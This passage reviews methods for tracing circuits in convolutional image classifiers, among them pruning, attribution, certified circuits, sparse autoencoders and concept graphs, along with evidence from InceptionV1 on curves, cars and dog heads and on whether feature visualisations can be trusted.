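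The two tests can give opposite answers. In the pooling window with two 6s, keeping either one alone preserves the output, but removing just one doesn't change it. For a unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are both 1, removing a turns the output off, but keeping a alone doesn't turn it on. The main studies of convolutional circuits used different tests, so comparing their results requires care.

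### Pruning while preserving one feature

In 2022, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez described a way to keep only the connections that a chosen channel needs, in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. The connections they remove are the grids of weights between pairs of channels, which they call kernels. If f(x) is the target's value on image x and g(x) is its value after pruning, the aim is to minimise

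Σ |f(x) − g(x)|, summed over the images, with at most κ kernels kept

Pruning either keeps each kernel's trained weights or sets them all to zero. The network is not retrained, so the circuit consists of connections it already uses.

Nobody can test every subset of thousands of kernels. Hamblin and colleagues therefore score each kernel separately, add up its scores over the images and keep the kernels with the highest totals. They compared four scores, three of which came from earlier work on making networks smaller:

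| Method | Score of a kernel on one image |
|---|---|
| ActGrad | Average size of q · ∂f/∂q over all positions, where q is the kernel's contribution to the later channel |
| SNIP | Average size of w · ∂f/∂w over the kernel's weights w |
| FORCE | The SNIP score, recalculated in ten rounds as the network shrinks |
| Weight magnitude | Average size of w, regardless of the image |

ActGrad multiplies a connection's activation by its gradient and removes the sign so that inhibitory kernels can stay in the circuit. It is closely related to SNIP because the activation q is a weighted sum of inputs, so the sum of q · ∂f/∂q over positions equals the sum of w · ∂f/∂w over weights. The two scores differ mainly in which terms have their signs removed before averaging.

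The main experiment used AlexNet, VGG-11, Inception and ResNet-18, all trained on ImageNet, and another AlexNet with extra training to push many kernels towards zero. In each network, the researchers chose 60 channels from the third convolutional layer onwards and, for each channel, pruned the network to 13 sizes, from 99% of the connected kernels down to 0.1%. They measured success by the absolute correlation between the channel's responses to 2,000 images before and after pruning.

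The three gradient-based scores did about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in places, and all three did better than weight magnitude. FORCE has a theoretical advantage because it rescores each kernel after removing others, but it didn't produce better circuits. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that errors can accumulate because each round approximates the previous, already pruned network.

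Circuit size varied greatly between channels. In the AlexNet with extra training, all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers gave responses that correlated above 0.99 with their original responses when half their kernels were kept. With fewer kernels, the correlation fell quickly for some channels but stayed high for others even at 0.1%. One channel in the third layer of AlexNet was pruned from 12,864 kernels to 13 and its responses were still highly correlated with the originals. The optimised image for this channel suggests a complicated pattern, but the strongest connections in the small circuit detect a magenta dot to the right of centre.

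Correlation is a lenient measure of whether a circuit reproduces the original responses. A circuit whose responses are all half as large as the original ones has a correlation of 1, and so does one whose responses are all reversed in sign, because the researchers ignored the correlation's sign. Either circuit would give the next layer the wrong values. The heaviest pruning also cut some targets off completely. This happened to 5.7% of circuits in the specially trained AlexNet when 1% of the kernels remained, and to 80.7% when 0.1% remained.

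The same method can find the connections behind a channel's response to particular images. One channel in the last convolutional layer responded to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network once for each group of images and measured how far the channel's responses moved from their original values. Each circuit could be made small enough to lose the responses to the other group while still preserving those to its own. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. When the researchers instead divided the images at random, the two circuits were nearly the same, so the earlier difference came from the content of the images.

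Pruning also split a circle detector into separate circuits, although the detector doesn't respond to unrelated things. A circuit pruned for one arc still responded to arcs of other sizes but no longer responded to arcs at other angles. Circuits for two different angles shared less than a tenth of their kernels.

### Cross-layer attribution

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, look for a group of channels that work together on a set of example images. For an earlier channel m and a channel n in the next chosen layer, they calculate

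A(m, n) = |a(m)| · ∂‖x(n)‖/∂a(m), averaged over the images

where a(m) is the earlier activation and ‖x(n)‖ is the norm of the later channel's output. Their method, cross-layer attribution, then builds the circuit in four steps:

1. In the first layer, choose the k channels with the highest total scores towards the whole next layer.
2. In each later layer, choose the k channels that receive the highest total scores from the channels already chosen below.
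3. Go back down, choosing the k channels in each layer with the highest total scores towards the chosen channels above, then go up again as in step 2.
4. Repeat step 3 until the circuit stops changing.

This procedure can revise its earlier choices, unlike a greedy trace from one target. With k = 5 and 100 photographs of cars, it found all four channels of the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had identified by hand in InceptionV1, along with other car detectors. Rajaram and colleagues emphasise the limitation of fixing the number of channels per layer, since a feature may need many channels in one layer and few in another. Circuits of successive sizes overlapped by at least 85%, so the choice of k made little difference to which channels came first.

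To test the connections, the researchers zero the circuit's channels in its first layer and recalculate the second layer. They then restore every second-layer channel outside the circuit to its original value and run the rest of the network. Any damage must therefore pass from the circuit's first-layer channels to its second-layer channels.

They applied this test to an InceptionV1 retrained on composite pictures, each with two objects on a plain background. The pictures combined ten kinds of object into 20 classes, such as "tabby and pyjamas". Removing random channels, or those with the largest weights, had a negligible effect on accuracy. Removing the most active channels had a clear effect, and removing the attribution circuits had a much larger one. Without its sports-car circuit, the network spread its prediction for a picture of a sports car and a loafer about evenly over the classes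 that contain a loafer. This is good evidence that the circuit carried information about the sports car and little else. But training on composite classes encourages a network to detect the objects separately, so circuits in an ordinary classifier may be harder to isolate.

Rajaram and colleagues also tested the car circuit in the ordinary InceptionV1, replacing values along its paths with those from a photograph of a banana rather than with zeros. This changed the network's output on sports cars more than the same replacement did in circuits chosen at random, by weight, or by attribution to the output.

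A second test removes the whole circuit by zeroing its channels in every layer and restoring all other channels to their original values. As printed, the algorithm gives the layers above the circuit the same input as if only the circuit's channels in its last layer were zeroed. It therefore measures the importance of those last channels and provides no evidence about the connections below them.

Rajaram and colleagues applied this stronger removal to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Written words can mislead CLIP, so it may mislabel a picture of a red traffic light with "green traffic light" written on it. After they removed a text-detecting circuit containing 6% of one layer's connections, accuracy on such pictures rose from 3% to 87%. They had tried three layers and several circuit sizes. The gain shows that the removed channels carried the misleading text, even if the circuit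 misdescribes how CLIP computes them.

### Granular Concept Circuits

Both methods so far produce one circuit per feature or set of images. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) instead divides the network's response to one photograph into many circuits. Each circuit starts at a channel whose response to the photograph is in the top 1% of that channel's responses across the dataset, and grows forward through the later layers. The method links an earlier channel to a later one if two scores are both high enough.

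Kwon and colleagues compute the first score, the Neuron Sensitivity Score, by ablation. They set the earlier channel to zero, record how much the activation of each channel in the next layer falls, count any rise as zero, and divide each fall by the total. The second, the Semantic Flow Score, is the share of the earlier channel's most activating images that also strongly activate the later channel. The threshold for the first score comes from a statistical model of its extreme values, and the threshold for the second is its average over the next layer.

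The first score measures how an earlier channel's influence is divided among later channels, not how much of a later channel's value depends on it. Suppose removing one channel lowers a single later channel from 100 to 99 and affects nothing else. That link has a score of 1, although the later channel lost only 1% of its value. If removing another channel lowers 50 later channels from 2 to 1, each link has a score of 0.02, although each later channel lost half its value. Finding a later channel's main inputs would require dividing each effect on it by the total over the earlier channels.

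The second score removes links between channels that seem unrelated, which makes the circuits easier to read but can also discard real dependencies. For example, a curve detector may feed detectors of wheels, faces and letters even though the images that activate it most show none of these. Inhibitory links also disappear, because the first score counts only decreases.

Kwon and colleagues zeroed every channel in the circuits for a photograph and measured the network's score for the image. As controls, they removed the same number of channels at random, or only from outside the circuits. The table gives averages over 100 ImageNet photographs:

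| Network | Nothing removed | Circuit channels removed | Random channels removed | Channels outside the circuits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain important channels, but the controls are weak. The method starts from unusually active channels, whereas many random channels are barely active on a given photograph, so zeroing them changes little. Equally active channels would make a fairer comparison, like the one Rajaram and colleagues included. The test also removes channels from many circuits at once, so it doesn't check individual links.

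A separate test removed or added links in order of their scores in the last block of ResNet-50. Removing the strongest links first damaged performance, and adding them first restored it. Performance changed slightly more steeply with the links from cross-layer attribution, which suggests that they were ranked a little better by importance for the output. Kwon and colleagues accept their method's slightly weaker ranking in exchange for finer detail, such as 17 circuits for one photograph of a scoreboard, including separate ones for the sky, the flags and the clock.

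### How large a circuit is

In these studies, pruning by scores based on a network's responses to images gives more useful circuits than pruning by weight size. The studies disagree on a typical circuit size, partly because they count different units, such as channels or kernels. A circuit that keeps a third of the channels in each of two layers contains at most a ninth of the kernels between them. If it keeps five channels in each of two 512-channel layers, it contains at most 25 of the 262,144 kernels, or about 0.01%.

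A circuit's size also depends on the method's settings. Rajaram and colleagues fix the number of channels in advance, and Kwon and colleagues set thresholds. Hamblin and colleagues report how well circuits of each size preserve the feature, which is more informative because it shows how much a smaller circuit loses. Kwon and colleagues found that loosening their threshold enlarged the circuits, but removing these larger circuits did little more damage. They suggest that much of the network is redundant for any one photograph.

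Circuits made of connections can be even smaller. Żukowska and colleagues remove connections from a vision transformer one at a time, and keep each removal if it barely changes the score for the correct class. Their circuits are up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. The kernels that Hamblin and colleagues prune are also connections, although Żukowska and colleagues describe earlier circuits in vision networks as sets of neurons or channels.

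### Whether a circuit works on other images

Hamblin and colleagues scored kernels and measured the correlation on the same 2,000 images, so their main result doesn't show how a circuit performs on new images. The terrier and cylinder circuits show that a circuit can fail on them. A circuit may preserve a channel's response to the chosen images while leaving out connections that affect its response to others.

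*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, that changing a few example images can change the circuit. Its procedure works with any method for finding circuits. It deletes each example image with a probability of 60%, finds a circuit from the remaining images, and repeats this 1,000 times. A channel enters the final circuit only if it appears in more than 95% of these circuits, with allowance for sampling error.

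This vote comes with a guarantee. If p is the deletion probability and τ is the required share of votes, the decisions about channels stay the same after up to r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this is 0.598/0.511 ≈ 1.17, so r = 1. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence but covers a change to only one image. It also applies only to channels with a clear vote for or against them, and the final circuit leaves out the undecided ones.

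The practical gains were larger than that modest guarantee suggests. Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, set all the other channels to zero and measured accuracy on images of each class. The table shows the best result over all circuit sizes:

| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83%, with 70% of channels | 95%, with 34% of channels |
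| ImageNet-A, photographs that classifiers often get wrong | 7% | 60%, with 40% of channels | 94%, with 34% of channels |

For digital watches, the vote kept channels that responded to watch faces and dropped many that responded to hands and wrists. This suggests that certification removes features for things that merely appear alongside the object in some photographs.

The accuracy figures can mislead because the test uses only images of the circuit's own class. A network that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Removing the channels that support other classes makes errors less likely on this test even if the crocodile detector doesn't improve, which may explain how a circuit can beat the full network by 87 percentage points. Testing the circuit on images of other classes would show how often it wrongly gives its own label. The correlation that Hamblin and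 colleagues used is better in this respect, since a circuit that responds equally to everything has no correlation with the original.

Anani and colleagues also searched for the circuits again, using the unusual images as examples. The certified circuits generally overlapped more with their ImageNet versions than the ordinary circuits did. This is stronger evidence that the certified circuits reflect the class rather than one set of photographs.

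### Why several circuits can pass the same test

More than one circuit can score perfectly on every possible image. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows this with a small network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕, and the repeated terms cancel, so the output is always x₂.

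The first component alone reproduces the output. The second and fourth together also reproduce it, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, as do the third and fifth together. No two of these three circuits share a component.

Removing components one at a time finds none of them. Starting from the full network, the search can delete only the sixth component, because deleting any one of the other five changes the output. It therefore stops with five components, although one would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that this kind of search can avoid such dead ends if adding components to a successful circuit never makes it fail. Real circuits can violate this condition under ordinary tests. For example, Anani and colleagues found that class accuracy rose and then fell as circuits grew.

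Redundancy has a similar effect in pruning. If two channels are interchangeable copies, ablating either one alone has no effect, so both score zero, and a method that removes all low-scoring channels at once removes both. A method that removes one channel before testing the next keeps whichever copy it tests second, because the feature depends on that copy once the first is gone.

The scoring rule can also change the circuit. Hamblin and colleagues rescaled their ActGrad scores so that every layer had the same range. Circuits that kept 10% of the kernels included nearly all the first-layer kernels with the original scores, and 35–60% of them with the rescaled scores. Rescaling preserved some features better and others worse.

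Hadad and colleagues also measured how often circuits that pass an ordinary test fail under slightly different conditions. They used small networks that classify images or help steer an aircraft along a taxiway (TaxiNet), with convolutional channels as components for every dataset except MNIST, where they used single units. Some circuits had matched the full network on sampled images. Others had matched it with the removed components set to zero or to their averages. The researchers then used a program that can prove statements about a network's output over a whole range of values. The table gives the percentage of circuits that still matched:

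| Dataset | Sampled images, tested on all nearby images | Zero baseline, tested on a range of replacements | Average baseline, tested on a range of replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5 | 46.4 | 33.3 |
| MNIST | 19.2 | 58.0 | 55.7 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6 | 38.0 | 40.5 |
| TaxiNet | 9.5 | 57.1 | 63.3 |

When they required this proof at every step of the search, all the resulting circuits passed and were usually about the same size as the others, so the fragile circuits had failed more because of which components they contained than because they were too small. Finding a CIFAR-10 circuit this way took about 50 minutes when the proof covered nearby images and 90 minutes when it covered replacement values, compared with less than a second for an ordinary search. Current verification programs also can't handle the largest networks. A circuit that passes the proof isn't necessarily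 unique, since all three circuits in the six-component example match the network on every input.

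## What the traces show about how features are built

The Circuits project of 2020 and 2021 traced InceptionV1 more closely than any other image classifier. Its researchers concluded that the network builds complex features by combining simpler ones in particular positions, so that edges form curves, curves form circles, and windows and wheels form cars. The evidence for this is strong for curves and weaker for features deeper in the network. InceptionV1 has three ordinary convolutions followed by nine blocks of parallel branches, so we count each block as one layer and number the layers from 1 to 12.

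### From edges to curves

Most channels in layer 1 respond to edges at one orientation or to contrasts between two colours. The edge filters usually come in pairs with opposite weights, so one responds to light on the left of an edge and the other to light on the right. Layer 2 is a 1×1 convolution, which combines channels without combining positions. Some of its channels add the two members of a pair. If e is the weighted sum of the first edge filter, the result is

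ReLU(e) + ReLU(−e) = |e|

which is large at an edge whichever side is lighter.

The 3×3 filters of layer 3 combine these edges side by side. About a quarter of the layer's channels respond to longer lines, and others respond to corners or to tiny curves made of short edge segments. Detectors for larger curves appear in layer 4. Layer 5 has ten curve detectors, each responding to curves at its own orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels.

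A curve detector in layer 5 takes most of its input from the curve and line detectors in layer 4. Olah and colleagues examined the 5×5 grids of weights between the curve detectors in the two layers. When a layer 4 detector is oriented similarly to the layer 5 detector, the positive weights form an arc in the shape of the layer 5 detector's curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The layer 5 detector's weighted sum therefore rises when short pieces of curve lie along the arc, each roughly tangent to it. Layer 4 detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc. If a layer 4 detector is slightly rotated relative to the layer 5 detector, its weights are larger at the end of the arc that better fits its angle. The grids for differently oriented layer 5 detectors are rotated copies of one another, a pattern called equivariance.

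This reading of the weights assumes that the channels respond to curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in several ways in *Curve Detectors*. In one test, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 image patches into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves at the wrong orientation, without seeing how strongly one of the channels had responded to each. The channel was active on only 11% of patches. It responded most strongly to curves, and its values before the ReLU were most negative for curves more than 45 degrees from its preferred orientation.

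Weak responses were harder to explain. Patches labelled as curves or imperfect curves supplied 55% of the channel's average activation, and the rest came from patches where the labeller saw no suitable curve. To find out why the channel responded to these, the researchers multiplied the layer-4 activations by their weights, as in a greedy trace, and drew a picture of the result. Many of the pictures showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. However, most of the patches labelled as curves produced a weak response or none, which the researchers attribute at least partly to labelling mistakes and the rarity of clear curves.

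Artificial images gave cleaner results. Rotating a photograph of a curve made one detector's response fade as the next one's rose. Simple drawings of curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average, and colour and brightness had little effect. But the detectors don't respond to curves very robustly, since barely visible changes in angle or radius could shift the response by several standard deviations.

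The network with hand-set weights in *Curve Circuits* tests the proposed connections between units as well as the label "curve detector". It shows that the algorithm the researchers read from InceptionV1's weights is sufficient to detect curves. InceptionV1 may also use other mechanisms, because its curve detectors have many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand.

### Circles, cars and dog heads

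Circle detectors repeat the arrangement at a larger scale. In layer 4, a small circle detector combines tiny curves from layer 3, placed around a ring so that each curve matches its part of the circle. It also takes input from a cruder circle detector in layer 3. Layer 5 uses larger curves in the same way to detect circles, spirals and S-shapes. Most of this evidence comes from weights and pictures of what each channel responds to. The pruning experiments by Hamblin and colleagues add some independent support by splitting a circle detector into largely separate circuits for different arcs.

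The car detector in layer 8 combines parts that look nothing alike. Its main inputs in layer 7 include channels for windows and wheels. Olah and colleagues found that windows excite the detector at the top of its filter and inhibit it at the bottom, while wheels do the opposite. Suppose each excitatory weight is 1 and each inhibitory weight is −1. A window above a wheel gives 1 + 1 = 2, a wheel above a window gives −1 − 1 = −2, and a jumble with both parts in both places gives 0. Without the negative weights, the jumble would also give 2, so the detector couldn't tell it from a window above a wheel.

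The car circuit also passed the intervention test described earlier, in which Rajaram and colleagues inserted values from a photograph of a banana.

The circuit for dog heads spans four layers and recognises heads in two poses, facing left and facing right. InceptionV1 has separate channels for each pose. Over three layers, each set of channels excites channels for the same pose and inhibits those for the other, and channels in the last layer then respond to both. The connections also depend on position. Channels that respond to a head joined to a neck take input from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, the excitatory weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend in different directions from the centre, so that the snout falls in the same place for both.

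Olah and colleagues were surprised by this design, because a network could detect dog heads by adding up eyes, fur and snouts without regard to direction. InceptionV1 also has some direct connections of that kind. The evidence for the two-sided circuit was weights, pictures and example images, and the researchers planned to test the circuit by editing the weights. Until someone does, it's uncertain how much of the final response comes through the left and right channels and how much through the direct connections.

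The same few arrangements recur throughout the network. One, which Olah and colleagues call a union over cases, adds a light-left edge to a light-right edge, or a left-facing head to a right-facing one. Another, inhibition by opposites, separates curves at different angles, keeps wheels from counting as windows, and sharpens the difference between the two head poses. Some channels depend almost entirely on inhibition. In layer 4, a detector of black-and-white regions has mostly negative weights to colour channels, so it is active where colours are absent.

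ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain’s Visual Neurons Actually Work* describes a small model of a neuron in the monkey visual cortex that combines filters in a similar way. The modelled neuron responds to small dots. Four filters detect the corner-like curves at the edge of a dot, and two others inhibit the response to long edges. A small dot activates all four excitatory filters. In a large dot, the curves are too far apart to do this, and the long edges activate the inhibitory filters.

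### One channel, several features

These circuits have clear labels partly because the researchers chose channels that were easy to label. Other channels respond to several unrelated things. The layer 10 channel mentioned earlier, for example, responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Its pictures show whiskers and shiny bonnets separately, so it isn't responding to some property that cats and cars share.

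The car circuit shows one way a channel can come to respond to unrelated things. Layer 8 has a channel devoted to cars, but Olah and colleagues found that layer 9 spreads the car feature over several channels that respond mainly to dogs. They call this superposition and suggest that it lets the network represent more features than it has channels.

A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has two channels and must represent two dog breeds and cars:

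| Image | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| Breed A | 1 | 0 |
| Breed B | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |

The next layer can detect a car with ReLU(first + second − 1), which is 1 for the car and 0 for either dog. It can detect breed A with ReLU(first − second), which is 1 for breed A and 0 for the others. The code fails only when both breeds appear together, because their combined values are the same as a car's. More generally, a layer with n channels can have only n directions that are perpendicular to one another, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The network can use these extra directions as long as features that interfere with one another rarely occur together.

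Superposition makes the simplest kind of trace misleading. Tracing the car detector in this example back one layer leads to two channels whose most strongly activating images may all show dogs, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network recognises cars by their resemblance to dogs. The numbers in the trace would all be correct, but the individual channels would be the wrong units to interpret. Cammarata more recently claimed that almost all channels in the last layer of a better-designed network are easy to interpret, which suggests that the problem depends on the architecture. In InceptionV1, it is a serious obstacle in the later layers.

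### Tracing between learned directions

One remedy is to trace features as directions across channels. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of small network that CODEC used to find groups of contributing channels, can look for these directions in the activations. If x is the list of all channel values at one position, the autoencoder learns directions d(i) and a constant b such that

x ≈ b + Σ f(i) · d(i), summed over the learned features i

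where f(i) is the strength of feature i at that position. Training rewards solutions in which most strengths are zero. In the two-channel example, the values (1, 1) could be one car or one dog of each breed, and the autoencoder would favour the car because it needs only one active feature.

The ten curve detectors in layer 5 of InceptionV1 leave gaps between some orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained autoencoders on the network's first five layers and tested the learned features with the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. Several of the missing orientations turned out to have curve features. A trace that included only the known curve channels would therefore have missed some of the curve information available to the next layer.

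Mixed channels also split into simpler parts. One channel responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder separated it mainly into a detector for each orientation and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on active features. As the penalty rose, the third feature's response shrank and the responses of the two single-curve detectors grew. This supports the suspicion, but also shows that the features found depend on the penalty the researcher chooses.

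Another channel, which responds to object boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. These are selected examples, and Gorton does not present them as a survey of the network.

The learned features also cross the network's parallel branches. Gorton first trained an autoencoder on a single branch of layer 5, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. In a later autoencoder trained on all the branches, even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features. A trace confined to one branch can therefore miss part of a feature even when it follows the right channels.

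Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued into layers 6 to 10 and traced a chain of features across three of them. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as the layer had channels and allowed 32 to be active at once. In layer 7, one feature responds to animals facing left and another to animals facing right. Both lead to a single animal feature in layer 8, a merging of left and right that resembles the dog-head circuit. The layer 8 feature in turn leads to features for white fluffy dogs and dogs' legs in layer 9.

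To find each link, Bozoukov removed the activation vector most closely related to the earlier feature, found the vector in the next layer that changed most, and looked up the feature closest to it. But an activation vector holds all the channels at one position, so removing it removes every feature there, and any of them could have caused the change in the next layer. It is also unclear what the layer-8 feature detects, since the paper describes it both as a detector of animal faces and as a detector of animals near the bottom of the image.

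Bozoukov claims more broadly that similar features stay in the same type of branch from layer to layer. The evidence includes the layer-8 feature, which has about 40% of its norm in the 5×5 branch. That branch supplies 64 of the layer's 512 channels. If the 40% is a ratio of norms, as the wording suggests, a feature spread evenly over all the channels would have √(64/512), or about 35%, of its norm in that branch, so this example would be weak evidence of specialisation.

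### Graphs of concepts

Traces of single features can't show whether the whole network combines parts in this way. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, built graphs that link the features of many layers for one class at a time. The procedure has three stages:

1. Divide images of the class into regions with similar activations, starting at the last chosen layer and subdividing each region at the layer before it.
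2. Blank out everything outside each region, run the regions through the network, and group those with similar activations. The average of each group, q, is a concept.
3. Estimate how strongly each earlier concept is linked to each later one.

For the third stage, a linear classifier finds the direction v that separates the earlier concept from random images. If a is the activation in the earlier layer for one region of the later concept, and f(a) is the resulting activation in the later layer, the sensitivity is

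S = −∇‖f(a) − q‖ · v

S is positive if a small step towards the earlier concept brings the later activation closer to the later concept. (The paper's printed formula omits the minus sign that its explanation requires.) The strength of the link is the share of regions for which S is positive.

This share measures how consistent an effect is, not how large. An earlier concept that moves 95 of 100 regions slightly closer to q scores 0.95, while one that moves 60 of them much closer scores 0.60. The scores are therefore not contributions in the sense used earlier, and their sum has no meaning.

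The graphs show parts forming larger structures. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, wheels and patches of asphalt in one layer lead to "wheel on the road" in the next. In GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), colours and bird parts in an early layer lead to larger bird parts, and then to separate concepts for blue jays and other jays.

The traces also show that networks combine parts of the scene, as they do parts of the object, and that the class depends on both. By the last layer, the networks had on average only about two concepts per class, usually the object and its background. For tow trucks, more than half of ResNet-50's concepts in the last two layers examined were mainly about the background.

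In graphs that covered every layer of VGG-16, MobileNetV3 and a transformer, the number of concepts peaked at about 20 per class, 30–40% of the way through the network. Some other trends depended on which layers the researchers included. Links grew stronger towards the output in graphs of four layers, but the average link grew weaker in later layers in the graphs of every VGG-16 layer.

As a check, Kowal and colleagues suppressed one randomly chosen concept in each of four layers. Accuracy, averaged over 50 classes, fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. Concepts with stronger chains of links to a class also tended to give that class a higher score. These tests show that the concepts matter to the class, but they don't isolate a single link between two hidden concepts, which is necessary to support a claim about how one feature builds another.

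The graphs can help explain errors. ResNet-50 classified a picture of a tricycle as a rickshaw. From the second layer of the graph onwards, its activations for the background and the folding hood were closer to rickshaw concepts, while the wheel and handlebars still matched tricycle concepts. Covering the hood would test this explanation, as with the dog's ear that Cheng and colleagues traced.

Kwon and colleagues object that the connectome does not fully show which parts of the network correspond to each concept. Their own circuits use channels for this reason, although a channel can have mixed meanings. *ConceptFlow* (2025) keeps individual filters and describes each by how strongly it relates to a fixed list of named concepts. It then calculates how concepts change between filters in adjacent layers. In its example of a handwritten 7, deeper filters were related to more class-specific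 concepts. But the fixed list can produce odd labels. For seals, "quadrupedal" ranked as highly relevant, probably because of a visual similarity.

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* also uses learned directions, and scores how much concepts in one layer contribute to concepts in a later one. It labels each concept with the effective receptive fields of the activations that express it, which link the concept to the pixels that produced it.

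But a direction found in a layer's activations may have no effect on later layers. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) prove that separate directions in some layer are necessary but not sufficient for a ReLU network to treat two kinds of input as distinct features. For instance, a later layer might have zero weights on those directions. Walker et al. call such unused directions spurious features.

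One proposed method looks for directions in the network's gradients instead. For each earlier unit, it adds up the derivatives of all the units in a later layer with respect to that unit. The vector of these sums is called a centroid. In a ResNet-50, the centroids for images of two different textures separated along different directions. Because the centroid depends on the later layers, it should ignore directions those layers don't use. But adding the derivatives can hide a dependence, because an earlier unit that raises one later unit and lowers another by the same amount has an entry of zero in the centroid.

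### Whole scenes in single channels

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) presents evidence that single deep channels retain information about the whole scene, including the background. All the methods so far rely instead on the assumption that a deep channel or direction represents some part of the image.

Shu starts with all the values of one deep channel and passes them back to the image, multiplying by the network's own derivatives. Between the main stages, small correctors can change the scale and offset of a whole map, but they can't add new shapes within it. Training adjusts only these correctors, so that a weighted sum of the pictures from all the channels reproduces the original photograph.

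The pictures from individual channels differed in colour and texture but showed much the same scene. To measure the resemblance, Shu calculated how much of the energy in all the pictures of one photograph lay in a single shared pattern. The average was 77.4% for ConvNeXt-Base on photographs of birds and 95.9% for ResNet-50 on photographs of pets, well above the levels in matched controls. On this account, a picture from channel i has the form

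V(i) = C(i) · B + δ(i)

where B is the shared scene, C(i) is how much of it the channel has, and δ(i) is what distinguishes the channel.

Shu then weighted each picture by its channel's connection to the predicted class. The positively and negatively weighted groups each contained the object and the background in similar proportions, but their sum concentrated on the object. If two channels have pictures B + δ(1) and B + δ(2), where B is the shared scene, and weights of 1 and −1, their weighted sum is δ(1) − δ(2). Class evidence would come from small differences between channels that all carry the same scene, rather than from a few channels that detect parts. Shu's compression tests also indicate that the channels are heavily redundant. A new linear classifier using a tenth of ConvNeXt-Base's final channels reached 87.50% on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.23% using all of them.

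These results challenge the habit of giving each channel one label. They are weaker evidence against the idea that channels detect parts, for three reasons.

Passing a channel's whole map back to the image can recover a scene even when the channel is a simple detector. For example, a channel without a ReLU might subtract each pixel in the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 from the one to its right, giving 0, 1, 0, −1 and 0. Multiplying these values by their derivatives with respect to the pixels and adding up the results at each pixel gives 0, −1, 1, 1, −1 and 0. This shows the whole bar of 1s, although each unit compares only two neighbouring pixels.

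The correctors also remove information about dependence, because they normalise the signal in each intermediate channel separately, using the same settings for every starting channel. Suppose one target sends signals of size 10 and 0.1 through two earlier channels, and another sends 0.1 and 10. After normalisation, the two targets' signals are the same size in each channel. Their spatial patterns can still differ, but the proportions that distinguished them are gone, which could make their pictures more alike. Shu's controls with untrained correctors gave poor reconstructions, so normalisation alone does not produce a clear scene, but the controls do not show how much it adds to the resemblance between channels.

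Shu's own ablations also found local preferences. Shu ranked channels by how much of the energy in each channel's picture fell on the tail of one Birman cat, then removed 70% of the channels and measured the average probability of "Birman" on test images of the breed. The probability was 0.61 when the highest-ranked channels were removed first, 0.83 when channels were removed at random, and 0.88 when the lowest-ranked were removed first. The test used one breed and a ranking from one photograph, but it shows that a channel can carry shared scene content and still matter more for one region, which is consistent with Shu's account.

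### Whether the pictures can be trusted

Labels are a weak point of all this work because they often rest on feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate a channel. Olah and colleagues argue that these images establish a causal link, since everything in them is there because it raised the activation. Two groups have tested this argument.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether feature visualisations help people predict what affects a unit in InceptionV1. Participants saw a photograph with a square covering one of two places, and judged which position had the larger effect on the unit. They were right about two thirds of the time when guided by the synthetic visualisations, compared with 60% without any guide and 50% expected from guessing. Ordinary photographs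 that strongly activated the unit helped about as much as the visualisations.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) raises the more basic problem that a feature visualisation may not show how a unit behaves on natural images. The team built networks with extra units that distinguish natural photographs from synthetic visualisations and send the two along different routes. These networks behave normally on photographs, but their designers can make a unit's visualisation show any pattern they choose. Ordinary networks have no such added units, but the team found that they also process visualisations very differently from natural images. The paper also proves that a visualisation can't reliably show how a unit behaves without already knowing a good deal about the function the network computes.

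The second finding is more damaging for this report's purposes. An image can activate a unit through earlier channels that photographs rarely use, so a label based on that image may have little to do with the unit's usual inputs.

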